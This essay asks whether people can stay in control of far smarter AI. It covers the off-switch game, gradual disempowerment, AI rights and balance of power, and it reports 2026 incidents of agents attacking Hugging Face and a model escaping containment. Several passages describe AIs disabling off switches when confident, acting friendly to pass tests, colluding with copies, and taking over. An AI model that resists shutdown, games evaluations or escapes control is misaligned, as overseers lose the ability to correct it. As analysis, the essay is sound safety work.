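OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents as a sign of growing risk. Those agents were far from superintelligent, so a large gap in intelligence evidently isn't necessary for people to lose control of an agent temporarily, though it may still be necessary for them to lose control permanently.

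Two months later, people at OpenAI did stop a model, but slowly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model got outside its restricted training environment on September 20. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

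OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause ended on October 1 and describes a new system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The pause is good evidence that people could still stop their most advanced systems in autumn 2026 and were willing to accept the losses. It is weaker evidence that they could stop a machine that resisted, since TechSpot reports no attempt by the model to do so. The faster switch also solves only part of the problem. In September people knew about the escape after 18 minutes, and most of the delay came after that, before anyone stopped the run by hand. An agent working five times as fast as a person could have done more than twelve hours' work in that time.

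### Losing control without a contest

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control to AI without a large gap in intelligence or an escape. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will need people less and may drift away from what people want, even though no machine has planned it.

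An AI only has to be slightly better or cheaper than a person to replace them. Each replacement can make sense on its own, because a company that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the changes to reinforce one another. A company that earns money with AI can spend some of it lobbying for laws that suit companies like it, and a government that taxes such companies has less reason to listen to voters who have lost their jobs. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since a ruler who can pay the army with it needs less from the population.

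People might still have an off switch throughout all this. But using it makes sense only when

qH > L

where q is the chance that the system is doing serious harm, H is the size of the harm and L is the cost of doing without the system. Say the possible harm is $100 million. If a shutdown costs $1 million, people should stop the system once they are more than 1% sure that something is wrong. If they have come to depend on it and a shutdown costs $50 million, they should wait until they are more than 50% sure. OpenAI could afford to interrupt a research run for eleven days. A country whose hospitals, banks and power stations all ran on the same system might not be able to afford eleven minutes.

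One serious objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people don't need to be useful to keep their influence. Most pensioners don't work or serve in the army, yet democratic governments tend to treat them fairly well because they vote and own property. Obedient AI systems could also warn people about the drift and help them organise against it. The argument is much weaker if property rights and elections survive. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves and would probably refuse an order to take their grandparents' pensions away.

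## Can the smarter system be made to obey or to care?

People may be able to make a smarter system obey or care, because they build it and so have some influence over its goals. Gorillas had no such influence over human goals. This is the main reply to the argument that people will lose control. It disputes the premise that argument most depends on, which is that a much more capable system would have something to gain by disobeying.

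Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, accept much of the pessimists' case, writing that controlling a far more intelligent system "may be nearly impossible" if it is trying to escape. But they think humans have one key advantage as designers because humans decide the system's goals and how it pursues them. If all it tries to do is help people achieve their own goals, extra intelligence only makes it more helpful. Yampolskiy adds that designers probably have to shape a system's motives while they build it, not after its release.

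Everitt and Hutter give two reasons why the advantage is hard to use well. First, human values are very specific, so listing everything that matters is difficult. They borrow Yudkowsky's example of a single happy experience repeating everywhere until the end of the universe. Nobody suffers, but most people find the idea repulsive because nothing ever changes or grows. The second reason is Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system that receives a reward signal for good work may find a way to trigger the signal without doing the work.

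Designers also have to choose between a machine that obeys people and one that wants them to do well. Russell proposes a machine that would obey people because it wants them to do well.

### A robot that isn't sure what people want

Russell would build a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences but is uncertain what they are. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how machines learn from rewards, contrasts this with a common method in which developers estimate people's preferences from feedback and then train a system to satisfy them as fully as possible. Russell's machine never treats the estimate as final, so it has a reason to keep gathering information.

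Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when such a machine would let a person switch it off. Russell was one of the authors. Suppose a household robot finds a pile of papers on a desk and considers throwing them out. It puts the chance that they are rubbish at 60%, in which case clearing them away is worth 10 points to its owner. Otherwise the owner needs them, and losing them costs 10 points. The robot wants the owner's score to be as high as possible, and it has three options:

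- It can disable its off switch and throw the papers out. On average this is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and leave the switch alone. The owner knows whether the papers matter and stops the robot if they do, so this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

The robot therefore asks, and it does not object if the owner switches it off, because that tells it the papers mattered. A robot with a fixed goal would learn nothing from being switched off and would treat it as an obstacle.

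Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does better by disabling its off switch. This holds even if the robot is very confident. For example, at 99% confidence, asking the human first is worth 9.9 points, while acting at once is worth 9.8.

### When the owner makes mistakes

Real owners sometimes choose wrongly. Say the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the papers are rubbish or not, and the robot believes with probability q that they are rubbish, where q is more than one half. Asking is then worth 10(q − e) and acting at once is worth 10(2q − 1), so the robot leaves its switch alone only if

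e < 1 − q

The robot defers to its owner as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 60% sure will tolerate an owner who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure will disable its off switch if the owner is wrong more than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They also let the robot's estimate of an action's value follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The robot's gain from leaving the decision to the human is then

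Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices closely follow what is good for them. The slope π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when the action gets slightly better. The second term is large when the robot already has a strong opinion and the human is likely to overrule it, an event called C. As the robot learns what people want, its uncertainty σ shrinks and it has less reason to defer.

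They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child "a big red off switch". A superintelligence might judge every adult to be about as competent as that toddler.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the basic result in a version where the robot has to learn from what the human communicates. If the human can make mistakes, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

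Designers could try to keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it more willing to defer but less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They expect that giving machines a reason to accept oversight will become harder as the machines' decisions become more complex. Their model assumes that the robot can learn what its owner wants only from the off switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide what to do.

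### When the AI knows more

An owner can also be perfectly rational and still lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell also co-wrote, give the example of a person who wants an AI to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on just one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

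| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the wrong code would crash the computer, and agree on version 2.0, for an average of +1. They average +1.75 if the AI instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So even an AI that wants exactly what a rational person wants will sometimes do better by not letting that person stop it.

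The AI could simply tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other side can make all the decisions without loss. An AI that could explain everything relevant could therefore leave the decisions to people.

An AI can explain in one sentence which version some code is for, but a superintelligence's reasons might be beyond anyone's understanding. In *Geoffrey Hinton advierte sobre el futuro*, Escobar (2026) reports Hinton's view that people will find it harder to check what AI assistants tell them, and quotes his comparison with rats, which don't understand numbers. Garber and colleagues show that partial fixes can also backfire, because giving the human more information, or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer less.

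In all these models, a robot disables its off switch only for its owner's benefit. Russell's machine obeys because it cares about people, so it keeps obeying only while their judgement adds something to its own. Once the capability gap is large enough, people have to rely on its care alone. If that care is slightly misdirected, they may no longer be able to correct it.

### Mothers and babies

Hinton thinks people should aim from the start to make AI care about them. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he told a Las Vegas conference in 2025 that trying to keep machines permanently subservient wouldn't work. He wants people to relate to a superintelligence as a child does to its mother.

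Geoffrey Hinton thinks any smart AI will quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects such an AI to replace people unless it acts as a parent to them, and he hopes that maternal instincts would make it want to protect people rather than overpower them.

He was still making the case in autumn 2026. Ma quotes him as saying in September that an AI whose main concern was human well-being might become safer as it grew more intelligent, but that today's systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them. In October he spoke at a science festival in Tenerife, and ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) presents the idea discussed there as an alternative to making AI an obedient assistant.

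By Carey and Everitt's change-of-mind test, a baby has a great deal of influence over its mother but very little control. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning when she is exhausted, but she won't let it have the kitchen scissors, and she will have it vaccinated even if it screams throughout. She takes crying as evidence of what her baby needs and overrules the baby when she knows better, much as Russell's robot would.

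So Hinton's example shows that a less intelligent agent can be fairly safe without controlling a more intelligent one, and safety may be what matters most to him. It doesn't show that the less intelligent agent can be in control. Whether people should accept such a life is a separate question. They would presumably have to accept it permanently, whereas most babies outgrow their restrictions.

### Can developers build in instincts?

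Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of what he had advocated for years, which he calls "objective-driven AI". According to The Decoder, such systems could pursue only the objectives people gave them, and only within built-in guardrails. The guardrails would include empathy and submission to humans, along with many simpler rules, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares the guardrails to the instincts that animals evolved.

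Hinton and LeCun agree that developers should build concern for people into AI. Hinton expects submission to fail, but LeCun includes it among his guardrails.

LeCun's approach works best for the simple rules. Engineers can measure how close a robot's arm is to a person and stop the motor, however intelligent the robot is. They can't measure submission or empathy as directly, so they would have to choose a substitute measure, and Goodhart's law would apply to it. A robot that scored points for following orders might persuade people to give it easy ones. LeCun's guardrails are also part of a type of system that he wants developers to build, but today's leading language models get most of their dispositions from training, so developers can't simply write empathy into them.

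Evolution had several advantages over AI developers in producing maternal care. Over many millions of years, mothers' traits spread or died out depending on whether their young survived, while developers mostly judge an AI by whether its behaviour looks good to them. Mothers also share genes with their children, so natural selection favoured looking after them, but an AI has no such genetic stake in people.

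A mother can't rewrite her instincts either. Hinton asked whether a protective disposition would last in a system that could change its own code, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE relayed in EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Rogelberg quotes Hinton's 2025 answer that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to lose their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die.

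This is a good answer to part of the problem. Parents who love their children would refuse a pill that would make them stop loving them. But a system would protect a mistaken idea of care for the same reason, and might resist people who tried to correct it. Its wish to keep caring also wouldn't necessarily protect it from unintended changes, such as a side effect of further training.

Even evolved care can go wrong. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks that have pushed the warblers' own eggs out of the nest, because begging calls and a gaping mouth are enough to trigger their feeding instinct. An AI that learned to respond to signs of human happiness might likewise produce those signs without making people happy.

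LeCun mentions a more encouraging side effect of parental instincts, which is that people and many other animals also tend to protect and befriend helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. This is probably a closer precedent for an AI that cares about humans than a mother's love for her own child. But the tendency doesn't reliably protect those creatures, since many people who find lambs adorable also eat them.

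### Could people domesticate AI?

Human Progress suggests that AI development is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection. It defines a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction people control. Breeders didn't let dogs that attacked people reproduce, and most breeds are now friendly. Similarly, companies decide which AI models to develop and release, and most customers want models that are safe and cooperative.

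Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disagrees, arguing that competition between companies and between militaries amounts to natural selection and will make AI systems selfish. Human Progress answers that people are still choosing which systems succeed, and that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. But it admits that the outcome depends on what breeders want, since people bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals. Armies may also want aggressive AI systems.

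Trouble could also arise without selection. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) agrees that an AI has no reason to share humans' evolved lust for power but argues, like Russell, that more resources would help it with almost any goal.

Domestication could also guide AI regulation, as in Darling's proposal to extend the laws on pets and working animals to AI. A guide dog can follow human rules without understanding the reasons for them. People could train AI systems to do the same, and ban systems that nobody can keep safely. This seems sensible for systems less capable than their owners, but the rules would be harder to enforce against a system that understood the law better than its owner and could hide what it had done.

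Human Progress accepts that domestication has never been complete. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. It says AI developers should do better, and its model is Douglas Adams's fictional cow that sincerely wants people to eat it. It argues that an AI should have no self-preservation instinct and should never resist being switched off.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. First, humans were more capable than the animals they domesticated, while a superintelligence would be more capable than its breeders. Second, breeders can select only for what they can detect. Human Progress quotes Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on "the whole machinery of life". A dog that hates people usually shows it, but an AI that understood how developers choose between models would have a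 reason to act friendly whatever its goals were.

People could also lose control over AI's reproduction. By the same definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam freely and choose their own mates. AI systems become more like cats in this respect as they do more of the work of designing and training their successors.

### What would ants ask for?

A superintelligence that sincerely wanted to obey might still be hard to instruct. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, as the ants would want. When a disease strikes, the humans don't know what to do, because they have only worked on tasks that ants can understand.

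In another memoir, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they breed them on huge farms, release them next to ant colonies and then spear them. The ants can't object to the farms, because they can't understand what a farm is. In a third, the humans are allowed to do only things that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

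The last of these arrangements resembles a rule that an AI may do only what people can understand. Such a rule helps people stay in charge but requires them to give up some of what a superintelligence could do for them.

Conitzer also considers humans who try to work out what ants would want if they understood more. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, that a few ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. He connects this with proposals like Russell's, in which an AI infers people's preferences from their behaviour. Ants' behaviour doesn't show whether they would want to travel in space, so the council has to rely heavily on its own theories.

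The problem would at first be less severe for people than for ants, because people can ask questions, learn new concepts and refuse a plan until somebody explains it. A doctor, for example, can describe an unfamiliar operation well enough for a patient to make a sensible choice. But explaining gets harder as the gap in intelligence grows, even if the machine is perfectly obedient.

### What do developers do now?

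The leading developers train their models both to obey and to use judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the businesses that build products on its models, then those from individual users.

OpenAI wants its models to consider what a person is trying to achieve with a request, as well as its literal wording. This is closest to the aligned type of control in Yampolskiy's car example, where the car guesses why its passenger wants to stop.

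Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude gives high priority to not undermining human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training may leave Claude with mistaken values that nobody has noticed. This requirement is narrower than obedience, because a model can refuse a task without preventing people from switching it off or retraining it.

Developers test whether such training has worked, but models sometimes recognise the tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, sometimes told testers it thought they were testing it.

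This makes good results harder to interpret, although it doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Suppose people think there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model is secretly disobedient. If a disobedient model would fail half of all tests and an obedient one would never fail, ten passes reduce that chance to about 1 in 9,000. But if a disobedient model recognises every test and behaves well in it, the chance stays at 1 in 10 however many tests the model passes.

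A model may also do little damage because it isn't capable of more. If that is the main reason the risk is low, people are relying on the one protection that is certain to disappear as models improve.

### What could survive a larger gap?

Most of these remedies weaken as the intelligence gap grows. Russell's robot defers less once it trusts its own judgement more than its owner's. Breeding for friendliness works less well on systems that can fake it. People's instructions cover less of what a more capable machine can do. Simple physical guardrails stay effective longer, but only if the machine can't find a way around them.

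A motive doesn't have to weaken in this way. A mother doesn't love her baby less because she is much more intelligent. A machine that valued leaving its off switch alone in itself, and not just as a way to learn what people want, could also keep that motive however capable it became. Neither motive depends on people being able to outwit the machine, but it is hard to confirm that a machine has either motive and will keep it through further training.

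A machine's willingness to stop is probably easier to check than its care, because people can order a shutdown and see what happens. Care is harder to define, and the most revealing test would be to give the machine irrevocable power over people. Willingness to stop also lets people correct mistakes in what the machine cares about. These are reasons to train systems to accept shutdown before relying on their care, whatever Hinton thinks of submission in the long run.

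But the shutdown test has the same weakness as the others. A machine that expected a better chance to escape next year would have good reason to obey every order to stop this year.

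## Could humans remain the equals of a much smarter system?

Humans could remain the equals of a much smarter system only while it would lose more than it gained by overriding them, and that becomes less likely as the capability gap grows. Having the system as a peer is still an attractive goal because it requires only that the system do better by cooperating with people than by overriding them, not that it obey or love them. People might therefore be safe even if designers got its aims somewhat wrong.

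### Hume's powerless creatures

The classic argument that equality requires power comes from the section "Of Justice" in the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was too weak in body and mind ever to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not. The creatures couldn't really own anything either. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote.

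This follows from Hume's view that rules of property and promising exist only because they are useful. They would be pointless if nature gave everybody more than enough, or if people cared about strangers as much as about themselves. They would also be pointless for somebody who never suffered from breaking them. A farmer stays off his neighbour's field partly because he wants the neighbour to stay off his, but he has no such arrangement with rabbits. If a superintelligence were to people what the farmer is to rabbits, it would owe them kindness at most.

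Hume thought that people's relations with animals plainly fit this description, but his human examples fit it less neatly. Europeans had such an advantage over Native Americans, he wrote, that they were tempted to think the same of that relationship, and they abandoned even humanity in how they treated them. In many countries men had reduced women to something like slavery, and were strong enough to maintain it as long as they stuck together. But women could usually "break the confederacy" through charm and persuasion, and so gain a share of society's rights. A weaker group can therefore sometimes win rights by dividing the stronger one.

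### Did equality ever depend on intelligence?

Many people would reject Hume's argument because human equality has never depended on equal intelligence. A physicist has one vote, the same as a person who can't read. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding didn't make him lord of other people or their property.

Some work on AI welfare supports this view. In *Control, Cooperation and AI Welfare*, Kathleen Finlinson bases moral status (mattering for one's own sake) on either consciousness, which she distinguishes from intelligence, or having complex, general and reflective goals and preferences. Humans have both, and would still have them if machines became more intelligent.

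I think this view is right about who matters, but we can't use it to predict who will be safe. Jefferson enslaved hundreds of people during his life despite his principle. Equality among humans has also depended partly on power. A century before Hume, Thomas Hobbes pointed out that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others. Even someone as intelligent as Newton was vulnerable to this, because he had to sleep.

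Some people have rights even though they threaten nobody. A newborn baby can inherit a house, for example, but adults enforce the baby's claim, and they could stop. A superintelligence might likewise respect human rights on principle, and people might live very well under it. This would still be a version of the pet outcome, because the superintelligence could override those rights, and being a peer requires something that the stronger side can't simply take away. Anyone who objects to living at another's mercy would object to this arrangement too.

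### What a thousandfold advantage does to trade

The most popular candidate is trade. Economists have known for two centuries that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that a human and an AI can each make two products, A and B:

| | A per hour | B per hour | What one B costs to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 1 | 1 | 1 A |
| **AI** | 1,000 | 100 | 10 A |

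The AI makes B a hundred times as fast as the human, but it gives up ten A for every B it makes, while the human gives up only one. The human therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in B. If the human spends ten hours making ten B and trades them for five A each, the human gets 50 A instead of the ten A they could have made in that time. The AI gives 50 A for the ten B. Making them itself would take six minutes, in which it could make 100 A, so it comes out 50 A ahead.

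This result doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If the AI became a million times faster at making both products, it would still give up ten A for each B it made, so the same trade would still benefit both sides.

But the calculation assumes that the human has enough food, land and energy to live on. Suppose the resources that sustain the human for those ten hours could instead run the AI for one more hour, in which it could make 1,000 A. The human's ten B are worth at most 100 A to the AI, because that is what it would give up by making them itself. A purely selfish AI would therefore gain ten times as much by taking the human's resources as by getting the human's work for free.

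The size of the gap in ability matters a great deal. With an extra hour, the AI could also make 100 B, while the human could make ten. The human's work would be worth more than the upkeep only if the AI were less than ten times better at making B, the task at which the human has a comparative advantage. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than ignoring each other, but not that it is better than theft.

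If somebody enforces property rights, the AI can't take people's resources, and trade can continue however much smarter it is. But people who own only their labour would still struggle to survive, a bit like horses after the car arrived. They could earn at most 100 A for ten hours' work, while the AI would pay up to 1,000 A for the food and energy they need to live. Landowners would do much better, since they could live off their land or rent part of it to the AI at a high price. People's property would therefore protect them more than their work, and they could keep it only as long as somebody enforced the law.

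Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, are more hopeful about human labour in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They imagine an AI that cares only about discovering prime numbers. If it is short of energy, it has good reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". But if it is short of computer chips, it can gain by paying people to maintain its servers, because keeping people alive uses no chips. In that case, human work could stay valuable however intelligent the AI became.

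This is an exception to the upkeep problem, but I doubt it would last. An AI short of chips would want to build more chip factories, and eventually it would need more power to run the chips. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land could generate about 20 kilowatts on average, enough for ten or more of today's AI chips. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI could get around an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. They also accept that an AI with no shortages would have no reason to trade.

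For now, AI needs people for much physical work. In Asterisk's conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra notes that companies are already producing thousands of humanoid robots or more, but that the robots aren't very useful yet. She suspects the main problem is their brains rather than their bodies. If so, humans can't count on keeping the physical jobs for long after AI has taken the mental ones.

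### "We don't trade with ants"

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks ants could do useful work for humans. She is disputing a common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, carry glue to tiny cracks or move out of people's kitchens when asked. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. Grace estimates that such a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

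She argues that people don't make this trade because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would offer in return. An ant may also lack the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so communication wouldn't stop them from trading. A superintelligence might have ideas that no human could grasp, but a useful deal wouldn't have to involve them. Grace points out that even a deal as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a big improvement for ants.

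Grace is right that people often confuse being weak with being useless. But her argument has two limits. The first, which she recognises herself, is that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AI will probably eventually be able to do everything humans do. People could then become less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people.

The other is that communication makes threats possible as well as trade. Nobody can frighten an ant colony into cleaning a pipe, so anyone who wanted the pipe cleaned would have to offer the ants something in return. People do understand threats, and slaveholders used them to get a great deal of work without paying wages. Even the improvement Grace describes for ants depends on a threat. Ants that left the kitchen to avoid being killed would be better off than they are now, but nobody would call them the householder's equals. Salib and Goldstein make a similar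 point about law, arguing that if the law lets one side destroy the other at will, that side's offers "resemble threats much more than bargains".

### Could law keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to give AI systems legal rights, and they argue for it entirely on grounds of human safety. They start from an AI whose goals conflict with its owners' and which has a reasonable chance of winning a fight. The owners would like to replace it with a version that serves them better, and it would like to avoid that. They assign each side these payoffs:

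| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. If neither attacked, each would get 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein think a human promise not to switch the AI off would fail, because people would give something up by keeping it and get nothing in return, so the AI wouldn't expect them to keep it. A contract not to fight wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case.

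"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue anyone who wrongfully harms them. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In the paper's model, each deal is worth three points to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have got from a surprise attack.

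The model depends on both sides being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That is a mistake if the discount is steady. Suppose each deal is worth a fraction r less than the one before. Then all the deals together, however long trade continues, are worth

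3 / r

This is more than 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, a side would do better to attack at once if it saw more than about a 20% chance each year that the arrangement would collapse and leave it with nothing. Salib and Goldstein make clear that the payoffs are invented, so the 20% isn't a forecast. But the example shows how mistrust alone could end the peace, even if trade was going well. Salib and Goldstein agree that each side should attack if it expects the other to, which is one reason they favour granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous.

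They also cite evidence that trade and peace go together. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies were of roughly equal intelligence, and a superintelligence might do without people more easily than they could do without one another.

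### Peace on unequal terms

War is also wasteful, which gives both sides a reason to compromise. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win the rest. Each side would get 40% on average by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%.

If the AI instead has a 99% chance of winning, it can expect 79.2% from fighting and the humans 0.8%. Both sides could still gain from peace, but a deal they both prefer to war could leave humans with anything from 0.8% to 20.8% of the total. If the AI could win without destroying anything, humans could hope to keep at most 1%. Avoiding war is therefore a much easier goal than equality, and the terms for humans get worse as the gap between the two sides grows.

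This incentive disappears once AIs become powerful enough. Salib and Goldstein distinguish low-power AIs, which people can control without giving them rights, from moderate-power AIs, which would have something to lose in a war. High-power AIs would have nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from trading with them. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are high-power, Salib and Goldstein write, people will die whether or not they grant them.

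They think the middle range is wide, because an AI would have to win so quickly and with so little loss that people couldn't even destroy resources out of spite. People could widen it further by preparing a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. This would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people, who mostly use simpler chips. The idea is clever, but an AI capable of taking over might well disable the system first.

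A more immediate problem is that an AI with property could use its growing wealth to move from the middle range to the top one. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI couldn't buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. They would also deny it the right to copy itself freely and any broad right to privacy.

Somebody would have to enforce all this against an AI that might be better at hiding its activities than inspectors are at finding them. Legal rights might make an AI more willing to cooperate, but they can't replace control, because the arrangement needs a good deal of control to work.

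Courts usually let children back out of contracts because children can't judge what they are agreeing to. An adult bargaining with a superintelligence might need the same protection. People could use another AI to check the terms, if they had one they could trust. Otherwise, contracts between equals could work only while people could tell a good deal from a bad one, and they would probably lose that ability well before an AI could win a war.

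Finlinson proposes a different approach with a similar limit. She would offer AI systems money, computing time or other things they want in return for honest research or for admitting that their goals differ from what their developers intended. But she expects such deals to work best with systems that aren't very powerful, and sees them as a way to get through a dangerous period.

### A seat among rival AIs

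Humans might not have to match the strongest AI if several AIs kept one another in check. Suppose two rival AIs each have 49% of the world's power, humans have 2%, and any majority can get its way. Any two of the three parties would form a majority, so humans would have as much say as either AI.

This is the only route on which the gap between the two AIs matters more than the gap between humans and AI. Humans can tip the balance only while the gap between the two AIs is smaller than the human share. If one AI's share grew to 51%, it wouldn't need an ally. If the human share fell to 0.01%, the two AIs would have to be almost equal for humans to matter.

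The AIs could also make a deal with each other at humans' expense. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves by dividing up Poland, until nothing was left of it in 1795. By contrast, the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, partly because none of them wanted a rival to control it, and Britain went to war when Germany invaded in 1914. To be protected as Belgium was, humans would need to hold something that each AI would rather leave with them than see another AI take.

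Yampolskiy thinks several AIs are harder to make safe than one. Finlinson takes seriously the possibility that AI systems would cooperate with one another against people, and she answers in part that offering them deals at least gives them a reason to side with humans. Salib and Goldstein worry most that an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have much reason to keep the peace.

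Two copies of a model are likely to have more similar aims than any two countries. AI systems may also be able to inspect one another's code before making a promise, which they can't do with a human brain. Hundreds of agents already worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. Hume's women had to break a confederacy of men who were often rivals in love, business and war. AIs with fewer reasons to quarrel would be harder for people to divide, so a balance of power is most promising when the systems come from different developers and have clearly conflicting aims. But such systems might also fight, and a war between them could be very bad for everybody else.

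### Becoming smarter

People could try to close the gap in intelligence. David Pearce, in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects humans to edit their own genes, first one at a time and eventually by the hundred, with narrow AI helping them find and fix faults. Each improvement would help with the next, until people became superintelligent themselves.

Gene editing could keep people level with AI only if AI development nearly stopped, because a child born today with edited genes would take about 18 years to become an adult. The length of task that AI can complete has recently been doubling every 3.6 months, by METR's measure, and at that rate it would double 60 times before the child turned 18. The trend almost certainly won't continue for that long, but gene editing would be too slow even if AI improved much more slowly than it does now.

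Connecting brains to computers might be faster. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI systems could even pay to develop such connections if doing so made human workers more useful to them. Yampolskiy objects that the human part of a merged system would become a bottleneck.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a task takes a person alone one hour, and the person keeps doing a fraction f of the work while a machine does the rest s times as fast. The pair then works

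1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast as the person alone. If the person does a tenth of the work, the pair can never be more than ten times as fast, even if the machine's share takes no time at all. To keep up with a machine that is a thousand times as fast as a person, the human share has to be below a thousandth.

So a merger could keep people level with AI systems that were perhaps ten times faster, but hardly with ones that were a thousand times faster. With a gap that large, the merged system would compete better without its human part, and its owner would be under pressure to let the machine make more of the decisions. The person might still choose the goals and leave all the work to the machine, but that would be control rather than equality, and connecting the machine to a brain would make this difficult task no easier.

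A person whose whole mind ran on a computer could avoid the bottleneck, since the mind could run faster and copy itself. Nobody knows how to do this yet. It would also divide humanity, because anyone who preferred to keep an ordinary brain would face superior minds of two kinds, AIs and former humans.

### Keeping the gap closed

Yampolskiy would rather people didn't create a much smarter system. When the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked him what people would do if everybody agreed with him, he answered that they wouldn't build general superintelligence, and would get the economic and scientific benefits from narrow systems instead. A narrow system might be far better than any human at designing drugs, for example, but be unable to negotiate, hack or run a company.

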